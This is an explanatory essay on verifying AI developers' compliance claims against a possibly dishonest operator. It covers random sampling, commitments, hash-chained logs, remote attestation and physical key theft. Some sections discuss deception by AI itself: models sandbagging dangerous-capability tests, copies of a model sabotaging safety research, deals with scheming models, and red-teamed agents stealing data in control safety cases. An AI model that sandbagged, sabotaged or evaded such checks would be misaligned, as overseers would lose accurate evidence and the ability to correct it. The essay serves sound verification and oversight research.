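# Verifying Compliance Claims When the Operator May Be Malicious

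## What changes when the operator may be lying

Compliance verification means checking whether an organisation keeps a rule it claims to keep. In AI, the rule might set the safety tests a model must pass before release, or cap the computing power a company spends on building stronger models. The operator is the company, laboratory or state whose compliance is in question. The verifier, such as a regulator, treaty partner or customer, must decide whether the operator's claim is true. Many verifiers rely on an auditor, a third party that examines the operator and reports to others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the leading AI companies need deep access to confidential information, because outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. But even an auditor with that access can be misled if the operator forges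 its records, answers tests dishonestly or hides part of its activity.

This question is pressing in late 2026 because companies and legislators are discussing limits on AI development that rivals would have to believe are being followed. In September the heads of several leading laboratories said that development needs to slow down, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad among the obstacles. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the laboratories want a verifiable slowdown that binds everyone at once, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states face the same problem and may refuse to hold back if they cannot trust others to do so. In the United States, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center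 Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a proposed law, cites calls for pauses from the heads of AI companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

### Two claims

A hypothetical developer makes two claims. Claim A is that the model it serves to customers is the one that passed the safety tests. Claim B is that at most 20% of its computing in the past two weeks went to making models more capable.

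Claim A matters because test results may not apply to the model customers are using if the developer modified it after testing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which model version is running as commercially useful and feasible with current methods.

Claim B follows a proposal in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Under their scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by purpose, publishes each purpose's share of computing (every two weeks, for example) and has an outside auditor verify the shares. In their illustration, capabilities work takes about two thirds of an unrestricted company's computing and 20% of the computing of a company that is holding back. They count any job that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also serves safety, and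 they concede that the category is hard to define crisply. They also accept that executives might deceive the auditor, or that a group of staff might do so without the executives' knowledge.

### Four operators

Suppose an operator reports a share of 18%. A compliant operator reports 18% because that is the true share. In the other three cases, the true share is 30%. A mistaken operator believes the 18% figure because its sorting software mislabels one kind of job. A careless operator doesn't know the true share because nobody kept the log properly. A malicious operator knows the share is 30% and has arranged the records to show 18%.

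Mistakes and carelessness tend to leave traces. Totals fail to add up, two logs of the same job disagree, an engineer gives a figure that contradicts the report. Checks for consistency find such faults because the people who made them were not thinking about the check. A malicious operator studies the check first and then decides what to falsify, so its two logs agree. Baker and colleagues draw the consequence for a system made of several checks: an operator that wants to avoid detection will cheat where detection is least likely, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Three checks that each catch 99% of violations and a fourth that catches 10% give the verifier roughly a 10% chance against such an operator. (The rule of thumb leaves out an operator that cheats a little in several places at once, as Baker and colleagues note.)

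Financial auditors have long distinguished fraud from error. IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud in audits of financial statements, separates the two only by intent. It warns that procedures that are good at finding errors may miss fraud, because managers can override the controls that constrain everyone else and people who collude can make false evidence look persuasive.

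A detector's success at catching ordinary faults does not show that it can catch forgery, as an experiment on small neural networks demonstrates. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking whether a researcher trained a network as claimed, partly by using statistical detectors to compare the numbers recorded during training with those from a reference run. When the training data contained corrupted labels, a fault that a careless laboratory could introduce by accident, the best detector ranked the faulty run as more suspicious than an honest one 98% of the time on one type of network and every time on another. When the researcher had skipped part of the training and fabricated the rest of the record, no detector did better than 56%, where chance is 50%. The detectors work only if the recorded numbers come from the run being checked, and some of these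 had been made up. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters and the experiment covered only one style of fabrication, so the 56% figure is not an estimate of how well detectors would perform at a large laboratory.

### Soundness, false alarms and the trusted base

A check has soundness if it accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. That limit must hold for whatever evidence the operator chooses to submit, which is a much stronger requirement than performing well on past cases of cheating. Financial auditors promise a looser standard, "reasonable assurance", which the IAASB describes as high but not absolute and does not quantify. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels of assurance. Only the highest would rule out serious deception, and it is not yet feasible.

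The opposite error is to reject an honest operator. Nguyen and colleagues show that a stricter test catches more cheats but also rejects more honest work. Their full system rejected no honest runs on two types of network and 4.4% on the third. If a developer were checked every two weeks, with an independent 4.4% risk of false rejection each time, it would have a 69% chance of at least one false rejection within a year.

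Every soundness figure also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work honestly for the check to be valid. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol for drawing a random sample from secret data. Its stated requirements are standard cryptography that nobody can break, a public source of random numbers in which no large group of members colludes, and at least one honest server with an accurate clock. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* account, checks that rely on a chip's security features require trust in both the firm that designed the chip and the firm that made it. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the person doing the checking is honest.

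A mathematical check can be no more reliable than the trusted base it depends on. Suppose a check accepts a false claim one time in a million, provided that a certain sensor is genuine. If there is a 5% chance that the operator controls the sensor and can make it report anything, the verifier's risk of accepting a false claim is about 5%.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every method uses three cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code whether the file holds one word or a model of several terabytes. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, so matching codes show that two files are identical.

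A digital signature ties a statement to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key holder signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is not evidence that the statement is true, as Karamuk and colleagues point out about the servers in their own protocol. It still helps the verifier, because an operator that signs a false report will find it hard to deny having made it.

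A commitment lets someone fix a piece of information now and reveal it later. Suppose the developer must fix its figure for Claim B, 18%, on Monday but will disclose it only on Friday, after the auditor has collected other evidence. On Monday the developer attaches a long random number, called the salt, to the figure, hashes the two together and gives the auditor the resulting code. If it hashed the figure alone, the auditor could hash all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched. On Friday the developer reveals the figure and the salt, and the auditor repeats the calculation. To change the figure to 20, the developer would have to find a salt that turns "20" into Monday's code, which no computer could feasibly do. The auditor therefore learns that the figure has not changed since Monday, but not whether it was true.

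For Claim A the same tools let the developer commit to the model file on the day of the safety tests. An auditor who later hashes the file on a customer-facing machine can compare the codes, provided that it is the file actually answering customers. (A zero-knowledge proof can go further and prove a statement about the committed file without revealing the file.)

### What random checks can find

No auditor can examine every job that a large developer runs. Suppose that a share f of the entries in the log is false, and the auditor picks one entry at random. The chance that it is a true one is 1 - f. If the auditor makes s independent picks, the chance that all of them are true is (1 - f) multiplied by itself s times, or (1 - f)^s. The chance of hitting at least one false entry is therefore

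1 - (1 - f)^s

An auditor can also start from the detection rate it wants and solve for s. Nuclear inspectors plan in this direction: *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes sampling plans that must detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material with a required probability. For a 95% chance of hitting a false entry, the formula gives these numbers:

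| Share of entries that is false | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The length of the log does not appear in the formula, so a small sample can detect widespread falsification even in a long log, but sampling is poor at catching a single false entry. In practice auditors do not pick the same entry twice, which slightly improves their chance of finding a false one. If m of N entries are false, the exact chance of missing them all is the number of ways to choose s entries from the N - m true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose s from all N. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) includes the proof that this is never larger than (1 - f)^s, so the simple formula never understates the chance of missing them. The difference is usually tiny. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks of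 computation are false, and a sample of ten finds at least one of them about 65% of the time by either calculation.

Checking each piece of a computation more rigorously does not make up for checking too few pieces. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that attaches a cryptographic proof to three randomly chosen pieces out of 161. If one piece is false, the sample includes it only 1.9% of the time, however strong the proofs are.

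An auditor can also check a false entry without recognising it as false. Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula by re-running ten random stretches of each training run. With 10% of a run fabricated, the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs escape detection. Between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. In the worst group, 22 of 45 runs escaped. In 21 of them, the ten draws missed the fabricated part by chance. In the last, a draw landed on a stretch that was partly genuine, and the discrepancy stayed within the tolerance the system allowed for honest variation between computers. If an auditor recognises only half the false entries it checks, f in the formula halves, and 29 checks detect 10% falsification 77% of the time instead of 95%.

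For Claim B, Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects that the developer has classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Suppose that this pool covers all the computing classed that way, and that the developer reports using 20% of its computing for capabilities work when the true share is 30%. Then an eighth of the pool is falsely labeled, and a sample of 30 has a 98% chance of including some of it. If the true share is 21%, the chance is only 31%. A sample of that size can therefore expose a large breach of the limit but will usually miss a marginal one.

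All these figures depend on two conditions. The first is that the draw is random. In practice, the operator must fix the log before anyone knows which entries will be drawn, and it must get only one draw. Karamuk and colleagues meet the timing requirement by having the operator commit to its list and then wait for a random number from a public network that neither side controls. They calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 100, an operator escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw, but 88% of the time if it can make five draws in private and present the one it likes best. To prevent this, they register each audit under a name agreed beforehand, so that a second attempt under that name fails.

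The second condition is that every item is on the list. Suppose the developer's log covers 100 million chip-hours, 20 million of them went to capabilities, and every label is correct. Another 10 million chip-hours went to capabilities in a building that the log omits. The true share is 27%, and Claim B is false. But the log contains no false entries, so no number of checks will find one. Karamuk and colleagues state that their protocol covers only the items on the list, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for recording all the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, excludes undeclared machines from its scope. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore splits the auditor's work on a claim like B into two tasks, confirming that the computing the auditor can see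 went where the company says and establishing that there is no other computing.

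## Break the claim into premises and find who controls each

Lifland's split of Claim B into two tasks is an example of a general method. A claim is true only if several simpler statements, its premises, are true, so the verifier has to check each one. One argument for Claim A has three premises: the file that passed the safety tests has a certain hash, the file answering customers has the same hash, and files with the same hash are identical. It follows that customers are getting the tested model. The reasoning is valid, but the verifier would certify a false claim if the operator's machine reported that hash while running another file. The second premise would then be a fabricated premise, one that the operator has deliberately made to look true.

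Better cryptography does not fix the argument. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed file answered 9,900 of 10,000 test questions safely, but the proof would still be correct if no customer ever received an answer from that file.

Even a mathematical check can depend on a premise that the operator controls. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) describes hardware measurements that outsiders can audit without trusting whoever made them. One of its checks is for multiplication of matrices (large tables of numbers), which is most of the work in running a model. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random column of numbers x, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x. If C is wrong, one comparison misses the error at most half the time, and eight all miss it at most once in 256. For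 matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, eight comparisons take about 24 million multiplications, while redoing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

The guarantee assumes that whoever produced C could not predict x. When Alpay and Başaran fixed x in advance so that readers could repeat the check later, the check accepted a result that was wrong by half its magnitude. Four devices that agreed with one another to the last bit also accepted a result that was half wrong. Calculating x from the claimed result fixed this, because anyone who alters C then also changes the x used to check it.

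A proof can also be sound but irrelevant to the dispute. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a sale between two AI agents that disagree about what a product is worth to the buyer. The seller could prove what estimate its agent received, or that its agent followed a restrained pricing rule. These proofs have different effects, and in the model, verification allows a sale that would otherwise fail only when it covers the point on which the agents disagree. Similarly, a proof that the test software ran correctly doesn't help a customer who suspects that the developer swapped the model after testing.

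### From claim to premises

The first step is to write the claim so that an observation could disprove it. "We test our models thoroughly before release" fails this requirement. Claim A might become: "From 1 to 14 March, every answer to paying customers came from the file with this hash. In February we ran version 3 of the safety test on that file, with the attached settings, and it gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. The attached list contains every run of the test." The claim would be false if even one customer-facing machine ran a different file in that period, or if one test run was missing from the list.

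The next step is to list the premises. To check whether the list is complete, the verifier can assume every premise is true and look for a way the claim could still be false. For example, the file could be identical, but a separate filter blocked harmful answers during the test, and customers get the model without the filter. The list then needs a premise about the software around the model, or the description of the test has to include that software.

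For each premise, the verifier asks who produces the evidence, who controls its source, and what a liar would have to do to produce the same evidence. The producer and the controller may be different people. For example, an independent accountant may write a supplier's carbon report using readings from a meter in the supplier's own factory. If the meter is inaccurate, the report can be wrong even if the accountant is honest. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant, is working on this problem. It plans to develop ways to bind data to its physical source, and then to build proofs on the bound data that keep the rest confidential.

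For Claim A, the answers might look like this:

| Premise | Who produces the evidence | Who controls the source | What a liar would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file tested is the file served | Customer-facing machines, which report a hash | The operator, if it can change what the machines report | Make a machine report the tested file's hash while it runs another |
| The test ran as described | The operator's staff, who keep the test log | The operator, which owns the machines and the log | Write a plausible log of a test that ran differently or never ran |
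| The operator reported all the results | The operator's staff, who list the runs | The operator | Leave the bad runs off the list |
| The operator kept the same definitions | The operator, which publishes them before the test | Outsiders who kept a dated copy | Alter or discredit every outside copy |

The third premise is the easiest to fake, because a dishonest operator doesn't have to forge anything. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test one time in five. An operator that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of at least one pass, and it can report that run with every detail genuine. An auditor could study the reported run closely and find nothing wrong. Having the operator register each run before it starts would help, but the operator could still leave some runs unregistered.

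The fourth premise is the easiest to secure. If the operator gives the auditor a commitment to its definitions before the test, the auditor has to store only a 64-character code. Definitions matter at least as much for Claim B. An operator that uses 28% of its computing for capabilities can report 18%, without forging any log entries, by quietly moving a type of job that accounts for 10% of its computing into another category.

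The first two premises are harder because the operator owns the machines. A signed report from the chip (remote attestation) shifts some control to the chip's maker. Auditors who bring their own questions no longer depend on the operator's test log, but the model may detect the test.

Some evidence is hard to fake in only one direction. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to get honest behaviour out of AI agents whose abilities and aims are unknown. In their framework an agent can conceal a capability but cannot counterfeit one. A model that solves a hard problem must be able to solve it, while a model that fails may be pretending. This is awkward for safety testing, since many tests look for the absence of a dangerous ability. To pass such a test a model has to fail at the task, which a capable model can do on purpose. Chips show the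 same asymmetry: an operator can prove that it has 10,000 of them by using them, but no demonstration proves that it has no more. (A dishonest operator can counterfeit a model's ability too, by having a stronger model answer in its place, so even a success counts only if the verifier knows which model produced it.)

### How far evidence should move the verifier

The value of a piece of evidence depends on what a liar would have to do to produce it. Suppose the verifier starts with a 10% probability that the operator is malicious. Of 1,000 such operators, we would expect 900 to be honest and 100 to be malicious.

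The operator hands over a well-written compliance policy. If 95% of honest operators and 95% of malicious ones can produce such a document, 855 of the 900 honest operators and 95 of the 100 malicious ones do so. Malicious operators make up 95 of those 950, or 10%, the same share as before. The document may be sincere and useful, but the verifier can't use it to determine which kind of operator wrote it.

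Now the operator passes a check that honest operators pass 98% of the time and malicious ones 30% of the time. That leaves 882 honest operators and 30 malicious ones. The probability that this operator is malicious falls to 30 in 912, or about 3.3%.

The same calculation in general form uses odds, which here start at 1 to 9:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a malicious operator produces the evidence ÷ chance that an honest one does)

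The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the policy document it is 1, so the odds don't change. For a passed check it is 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.31, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 29. If the operator fails the check, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.02, or 35, and the probability that it is malicious rises to about 80%. That is a strong reason to investigate, although about one in five operators that fail is honest.

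A verifier that starts out more suspicious will remain more suspicious after a pass. A treaty partner that initially sees a 50% chance that the operator is malicious would still put the chance at 23% after the same pass. To bring a 10% suspicion down to 1%, the check would have to stop about 91% of malicious operators instead of 70%.

The 30% pass rate for malicious operators is the hardest figure to obtain. Verifiers can measure how often honest operators pass by running the check on cooperative ones, but malicious operators do not volunteer for trials. Testing the check on known faults is a poor substitute, because the detectors tested by Nguyen and colleagues almost always ranked runs with corrupted labels as suspicious but did little better than chance on fabricated records. If malicious operators actually pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the 10% only to 9.3%. The best available estimate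 probably comes from rewarding people who know the check in detail for beating it.

### What tamper-evident logs show

Operators often offer signed logs as evidence, but these can look more conclusive than they are. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40, it no longer matches the hash in entry 41. Updating that hash changes entry 41, which then no longer matches the hash in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who already holds the hash of the last entry can therefore detect a change anywhere before it. Alpay and Başaran prove that altering a single byte of their own linked records makes the audit fail, unless someone has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

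The chain of hashes can reveal only changes made after the operator writes an entry. Suppose that entry 4,112 of the log behind Claim B assigns 6,000 chip-hours on 3 March to safety research. If the job was capabilities work and the operator mislabeled it on 3 March, the chain won't reveal that the label is false.

The chain also does not show that the log is complete. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system built by their company, Aurite AI, that records every decision to allow or refuse an action by an AI agent. They warn that every record in an export can pass verification even when other records are missing. An export therefore has to state which period it covers and whether anything is missing. If the software cannot determine this, it should mark the export as incomplete, which an earlier version of their own system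 failed to do. Consecutive numbering can reveal entries that someone removed, but not work that never entered the log. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an agent that never contacts their system leaves no trace in its records.

An operator that controls both the database and the signing key can rewrite the log from any point, recalculate the hashes and sign everything again. The new log will pass every internal test. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that only someone who kept an earlier export can detect the rewriting. A verifier can limit the problem with little effort by collecting the latest hash every Monday. The operator can then secretly rewrite only what it has logged since the last collection.

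Oswal and Cadeddu therefore conclude that the verification software must run somewhere the log's operator does not control. Their paper reports a design in private pilots but gives no measurements of how well it resists a dishonest operator. If an attacker has privileged control of the machine, Alpay and Başaran's record needs a hardware root of trust, a component that verifiers can use to check the machine and that the attacker cannot alter.

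### A verifier with no outside channel

If everything the verifier sees passes through the operator, a malicious operator can show it whatever an honest one would. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1 for every piece of evidence, so a verifier that starts at 10% stays near 10% however much it reads.

AI models are in roughly this position when their developers make them promises, and there is a small literature on how a model could believe them. It stems from proposals to make deals with models that may have aims their developers did not intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying such a model to help prevent later, more dangerous models from seizing control. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a model pointing out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research, in exchange for resources later. In these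 deals, the developer is the operator, the model is the verifier, and the claim is "we will pay you".

The developer selects the model's training data, writes the text it sees and relays the results of every tool it uses. Potham (2026) points out in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that the developer could have made up a website describing the deal or forged a signed contract. Developers also have legitimate reasons to deceive models, because many safety tests consist of invented situations.

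Several proposals try to give the model a firmer basis for trusting the developer's claims. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests a string of text that the developer would use only when telling the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this idea into a set of rules, under which the company would block outsiders from using the string, log every use, publish quarterly compliance reports and protect whistleblowers. Public discussion of the policy would leave a record that might appear in later models' training data.

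All of this makes deception harder for a company, since more people would have to take part or keep quiet. But the model still learns about the reports and whistleblowers through the company. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to tell real internet discussions from synthetic ones, or will judge that a company is unlikely to fake them. It also acknowledges that a model can't easily check a published hash of the secret marker without an external tool, and the company could fake the tool's answer.

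Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) involves named individuals outside the company, who would hold contracts they could enforce against the developer, so that the model could rely on them and the courts. This helps if the developer makes a real promise and later wants to break it, but it helps less if the model cannot tell whether the individuals ever signed. Potham adds escrow, in which a third party holds the payment, and blockchain contracts, though he says it is unclear how well the mechanisms resist tampering. He notes that these two could also work for a model running outside the developer's control. Such a model might be able to inspect the payment itself.

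*A taxonomy of barriers* makes the most developed case for optimism. It sets aside the possibility that the model is wrong about everything, because a model in that position could do nothing useful anyway. The remaining question is whether this particular deal is fake. If forging the evidence would take more resources than honouring the deal, the deal is probably real. The paper argues that a model that does AI research for its developer should be able to judge this, because the developer needs it to have accurate beliefs about AI, including about methods for deceiving AI models. The model could even test those methods on a copy of itself.

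But the developer could falsify those experiments too, as the essay concedes. Having to make all the false results agree with one another would make the deception harder but not impossible. The essay estimates that one secure channel would be enough, whether in the model's initial training, its later training or its use, and says that current models have none. Training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents can already implant plausible false beliefs with moderate effort, and this seems to work at least as well on larger models. So none of the proposed channels is sufficient today. The essay leans towards payments that the model can verify at once and that nobody can take back, because the model then has to take less on trust. Redwood Research's essay on deals suggests that the developer offer more generous terms, to compensate the model for the risk that the developer will not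 pay.

A human auditor can end up in a similar position. Suppose an auditor reads the logs in the operator's online portal, on a laptop the operator lent, and compares hashes with the operator's software. Every check may pass, but the auditor has still seen only what the operator chose to display. The auditor can fix this much more easily than the model can, by bringing their own computer and a hash saved last month.

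### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation already set out claims and premises this way in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result or document to support it. The company that wants permission to operate usually writes the case, and a regulator reviews it, so most of the evidence comes from an interested party.

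AI researchers have adapted the format to models that may be deceptive. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret data. They do not accept the agent's good behaviour as evidence that it is harmless, so a red team, playing the attacker, builds versions of the model that try to steal data in an imitation of the real workplace. The argument then needs three main premises: the red team drew out the model's full ability to steal, the safeguards work at least as well in the real workplace as in the trial, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the trial to the workplace.

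This covers what the model would do if it were lying, but it does not protect a regulator against a lying developer. If the developer employs the red team, runs the trial and writes up the results, it controls the evidence for all three premises. It could give the red team too little time, or leave out the trial in which the data leaked.

Reviewers of safety cases look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. When the operator may be malicious, "the operator fabricated this" is a defeater for every item whose source the operator controls, and reviewers can easily underrate it by scoring items one at a time. Suppose a case has ten premises and a reviewer judges each to be 99% likely. If the premises could fail only for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten hold would be about 90%. But if there is a 10% chance that the operator is malicious and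 would fabricate evidence for any premise it needed, the reviewer must have reached 99% by assuming the operator is honest. A premise that is false whenever the operator is malicious can be at most 90% likely, and more documents from the same operator will not raise that limit.

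## Check which machine and program produced the evidence

Evidence signed with a key that the operator does not hold might raise that limit, whereas more documents from the operator cannot. Remote attestation aims to supply evidence signed this way. A chip uses a key installed by its maker to sign a statement about the program it is running, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates. For Claim A, this could establish the premise that the file tested is the file served. Without attestation, the verifier depends on a hash from the operator's machine.

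### From the key in the chip to the verifier's check

On servers, attestation comes with confidential computing, a group of hardware features that encrypt a program's memory and stop other software on the machine from reading or altering it. The protected area, called an enclave, can hold one program or a virtual machine with its own operating system.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how chips produce signed reports. During manufacture, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The operator can request signed reports but is not supposed to be able to read the key.

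The measurements are hashes of the enclave's software, taken as it starts. The hardware hashes the first layer before running it, and each layer then hashes the next before handing over control, up to the application.

Next, the auditor sends a nonce, a long random number that nobody has used before. Without it, the operator could save a good report on Monday, change the program on Tuesday and send the old report on Wednesday. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. In the notation of Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, slightly simplified, the result is

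report = Sign(hash of the program, nonce)

The enclave also creates a temporary key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The auditor uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Otherwise, one machine could pass the check and another could take over the connection.

The auditor then checks that the signature is valid under the maker's certificates, that the measurement matches an entry in a trusted list of approved programs, and that the nonce is the one the auditor just sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists these three checks in a design for auditing AI reviewers of grant applications.

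A measurement is only a string of characters, so an auditor who got the list from the operator would know that the machine runs some fixed program, but not which one. Trask and colleagues therefore build their software so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, and hence the same measurement. If the operator substitutes another program, a single outsider can expose it by publishing the mismatch. This does not work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because their makers keep the code secret. For those layers the auditor has to trust the chip's maker, although it can refuse reports from versions older than a chosen one. The secret code is also the same for every customer, which makes it harder to aim a hidden change at one victim.

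The auditor's own checking software is also part of the trusted base. It has to read files from the suspect, in a different format for each type of chip. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn that a bug in the code for one format can compromise the checks on all the others, so they run the code for each format in a sandbox, an isolated environment. For AMD's reports, this adds less than three milliseconds when the host computer accelerates the cryptography.

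### Adding the graphics processor

Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), but the report described so far comes from the machine's main processor (CPU). A report on the CPU alone would not cover the GPUs.

Nvidia's recent GPUs have their own keys and certificates, and in confidential mode they produce a signed report on their firmware and settings. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine this report with the CPU's own evidence. A program in the CPU's enclave collects the GPU's report and adds it to the data that the CPU signs. The CPU's signature then covers the program, its inputs and outputs, and the GPU's report. The verifier checks this signed evidence against certificates from Intel and Nvidia, so it must trust both companies.

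The protection depends on the generation of GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, encrypts data travelling between CPU and GPU but leaves the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The links matter because the largest models have to be split across several GPUs.

### What a good report establishes

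A passing report shows that a genuine chip signed the measurement of this particular program after receiving the auditor's challenge. For Claim A, the approved program could hash the model file, compare the result with the hash of the tested file, and start only if they match.

Attestation does not establish that the program's inputs are true. If the log for Claim B contains false labels, an attested program can add it up correctly and still produce a wrong total.

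It also doesn't establish that the approved program is harmless. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report. Their enclaves therefore run a modified operating system without logins, keyboard or screen. Somebody has to review the source code for such openings before adding the program to the list. The measurement must also cover everything that can change the program's behaviour. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses this technology, reports that on Google's cloud the signed reference values don't cover some start-up data from the host machine.

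A third gap is that the operator may have machines it hasn't attested. It could attest 1,000 servers and run an untested model on another. For Claim A, customers can help close this gap. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), every answer comes with a signed record that links the customer's question, the answer, and the model's hash and test result. A customer who gets an answer without a valid record knows that it may have come from an untested model. This protects only customers who check the record, or whose software checks it for them. Claim B has no equivalent check, because an undeclared training run has no customers to ask for a record.

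### When the suspect owns the building

Chip makers designed confidential computing to protect a company's data on a rented server from software run by the server's owner or other customers. Trask and colleagues say the owner would have to collude with the chip's maker to break this protection. But in a compliance check, the suspect is often the owner, who can physically open the servers without being stopped by a guard.

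Research published in 2025, including *TEE.fail* from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that physical access and cheap equipment can be enough to obtain the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek noted that keys taken from a CPU can also undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel and AMD regard such access as outside the threats their products address. Intel (2025) said it would not issue an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities for the earlier attacks, and its notice on *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. That position is defensible for a product sold to tenants of guarded data centres. Intel also advises anyone relying on a report to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners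 can show which machines they control. Such proof is useful if the owner is a cloud company with no stake in the claim, but if the owner is the suspect, it confirms only that the suspect has the machine.

The verifier cannot tell a report signed with a stolen key from a real one. Whoever holds the key can put any measurement and any nonce into the report, and the signature will still be valid because the key is genuine. Checking the mathematics more carefully will therefore not help. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, forged reports have passed the standard verification software.

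Academic designs usually exclude this case. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated tool to prove their protocol secure, assuming that nobody physically attacks the hardware or swaps the GPU. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that nobody can make the chip sign a false statement. The results are still useful against an operator that tampers only with software, but a verifier has to judge how likely a malicious operator is to attack the hardware as well.

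That judgment largely determines how useful the report is as evidence. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 operators are malicious. Suppose every honest operator passes. If 60 of the malicious operators would obtain a key and forge a report, a pass lowers the probability that an operator is malicious from 10% to about 6%. If something stops all but five of them, a pass lowers it to about 0.6%.

### Remedies and whom they require one to trust

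The Ritual engineer's essay distinguishes between isolation of the program, its measurement, and custody of the machine. An ordinary attestation report covers isolation and measurement but not custody. The remedies below try to provide evidence about custody or reduce the need for it.

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A third party keeps the machines | Rent, and moving secret models into another company's building | The custodian, its staff and any government that can compel them |
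| Tamper-evident enclosures | Seals, and a witness at every repair | Whoever makes, fits and reads the seals |
| Inspection | Staff time for each machine, at every visit | The inspectors, and their ability to recognise tampering |
| Key revocation | Little per chip, if the maker knows which keys to revoke | The chip's maker |
| A second device from the verifier | Hardware that can run the model, and someone to guard it | The device's supplier and whoever guards it |

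Custody by a cloud company is the easiest kind to obtain today. The largest providers have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so tampering would probably require several insiders. The verifier also needs evidence that the machine is in the provider's building. According to the essay, Amazon signs the reports from its system, and Microsoft's cloud adds a Microsoft certificate. Google's standard confidential machines provide no such statement, but a more restricted Google service issues a signed token that can serve the purpose. Intel has published a standard way for any owner of its processors to sign for them, but the tools were not yet available when the essay appeared.

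Some large developers are cloud companies, so an independent custodian might be a competitor. According to the essay, the United States can also demand records from a cloud provider and forbid it to tell the customer, and it issued more than 11,000 such demands in 2023. These demands threaten secrecy more than the truth of a test result, but a foreign treaty partner is still unlikely to accept an American cloud company as a neutral custodian in a check on an American laboratory.

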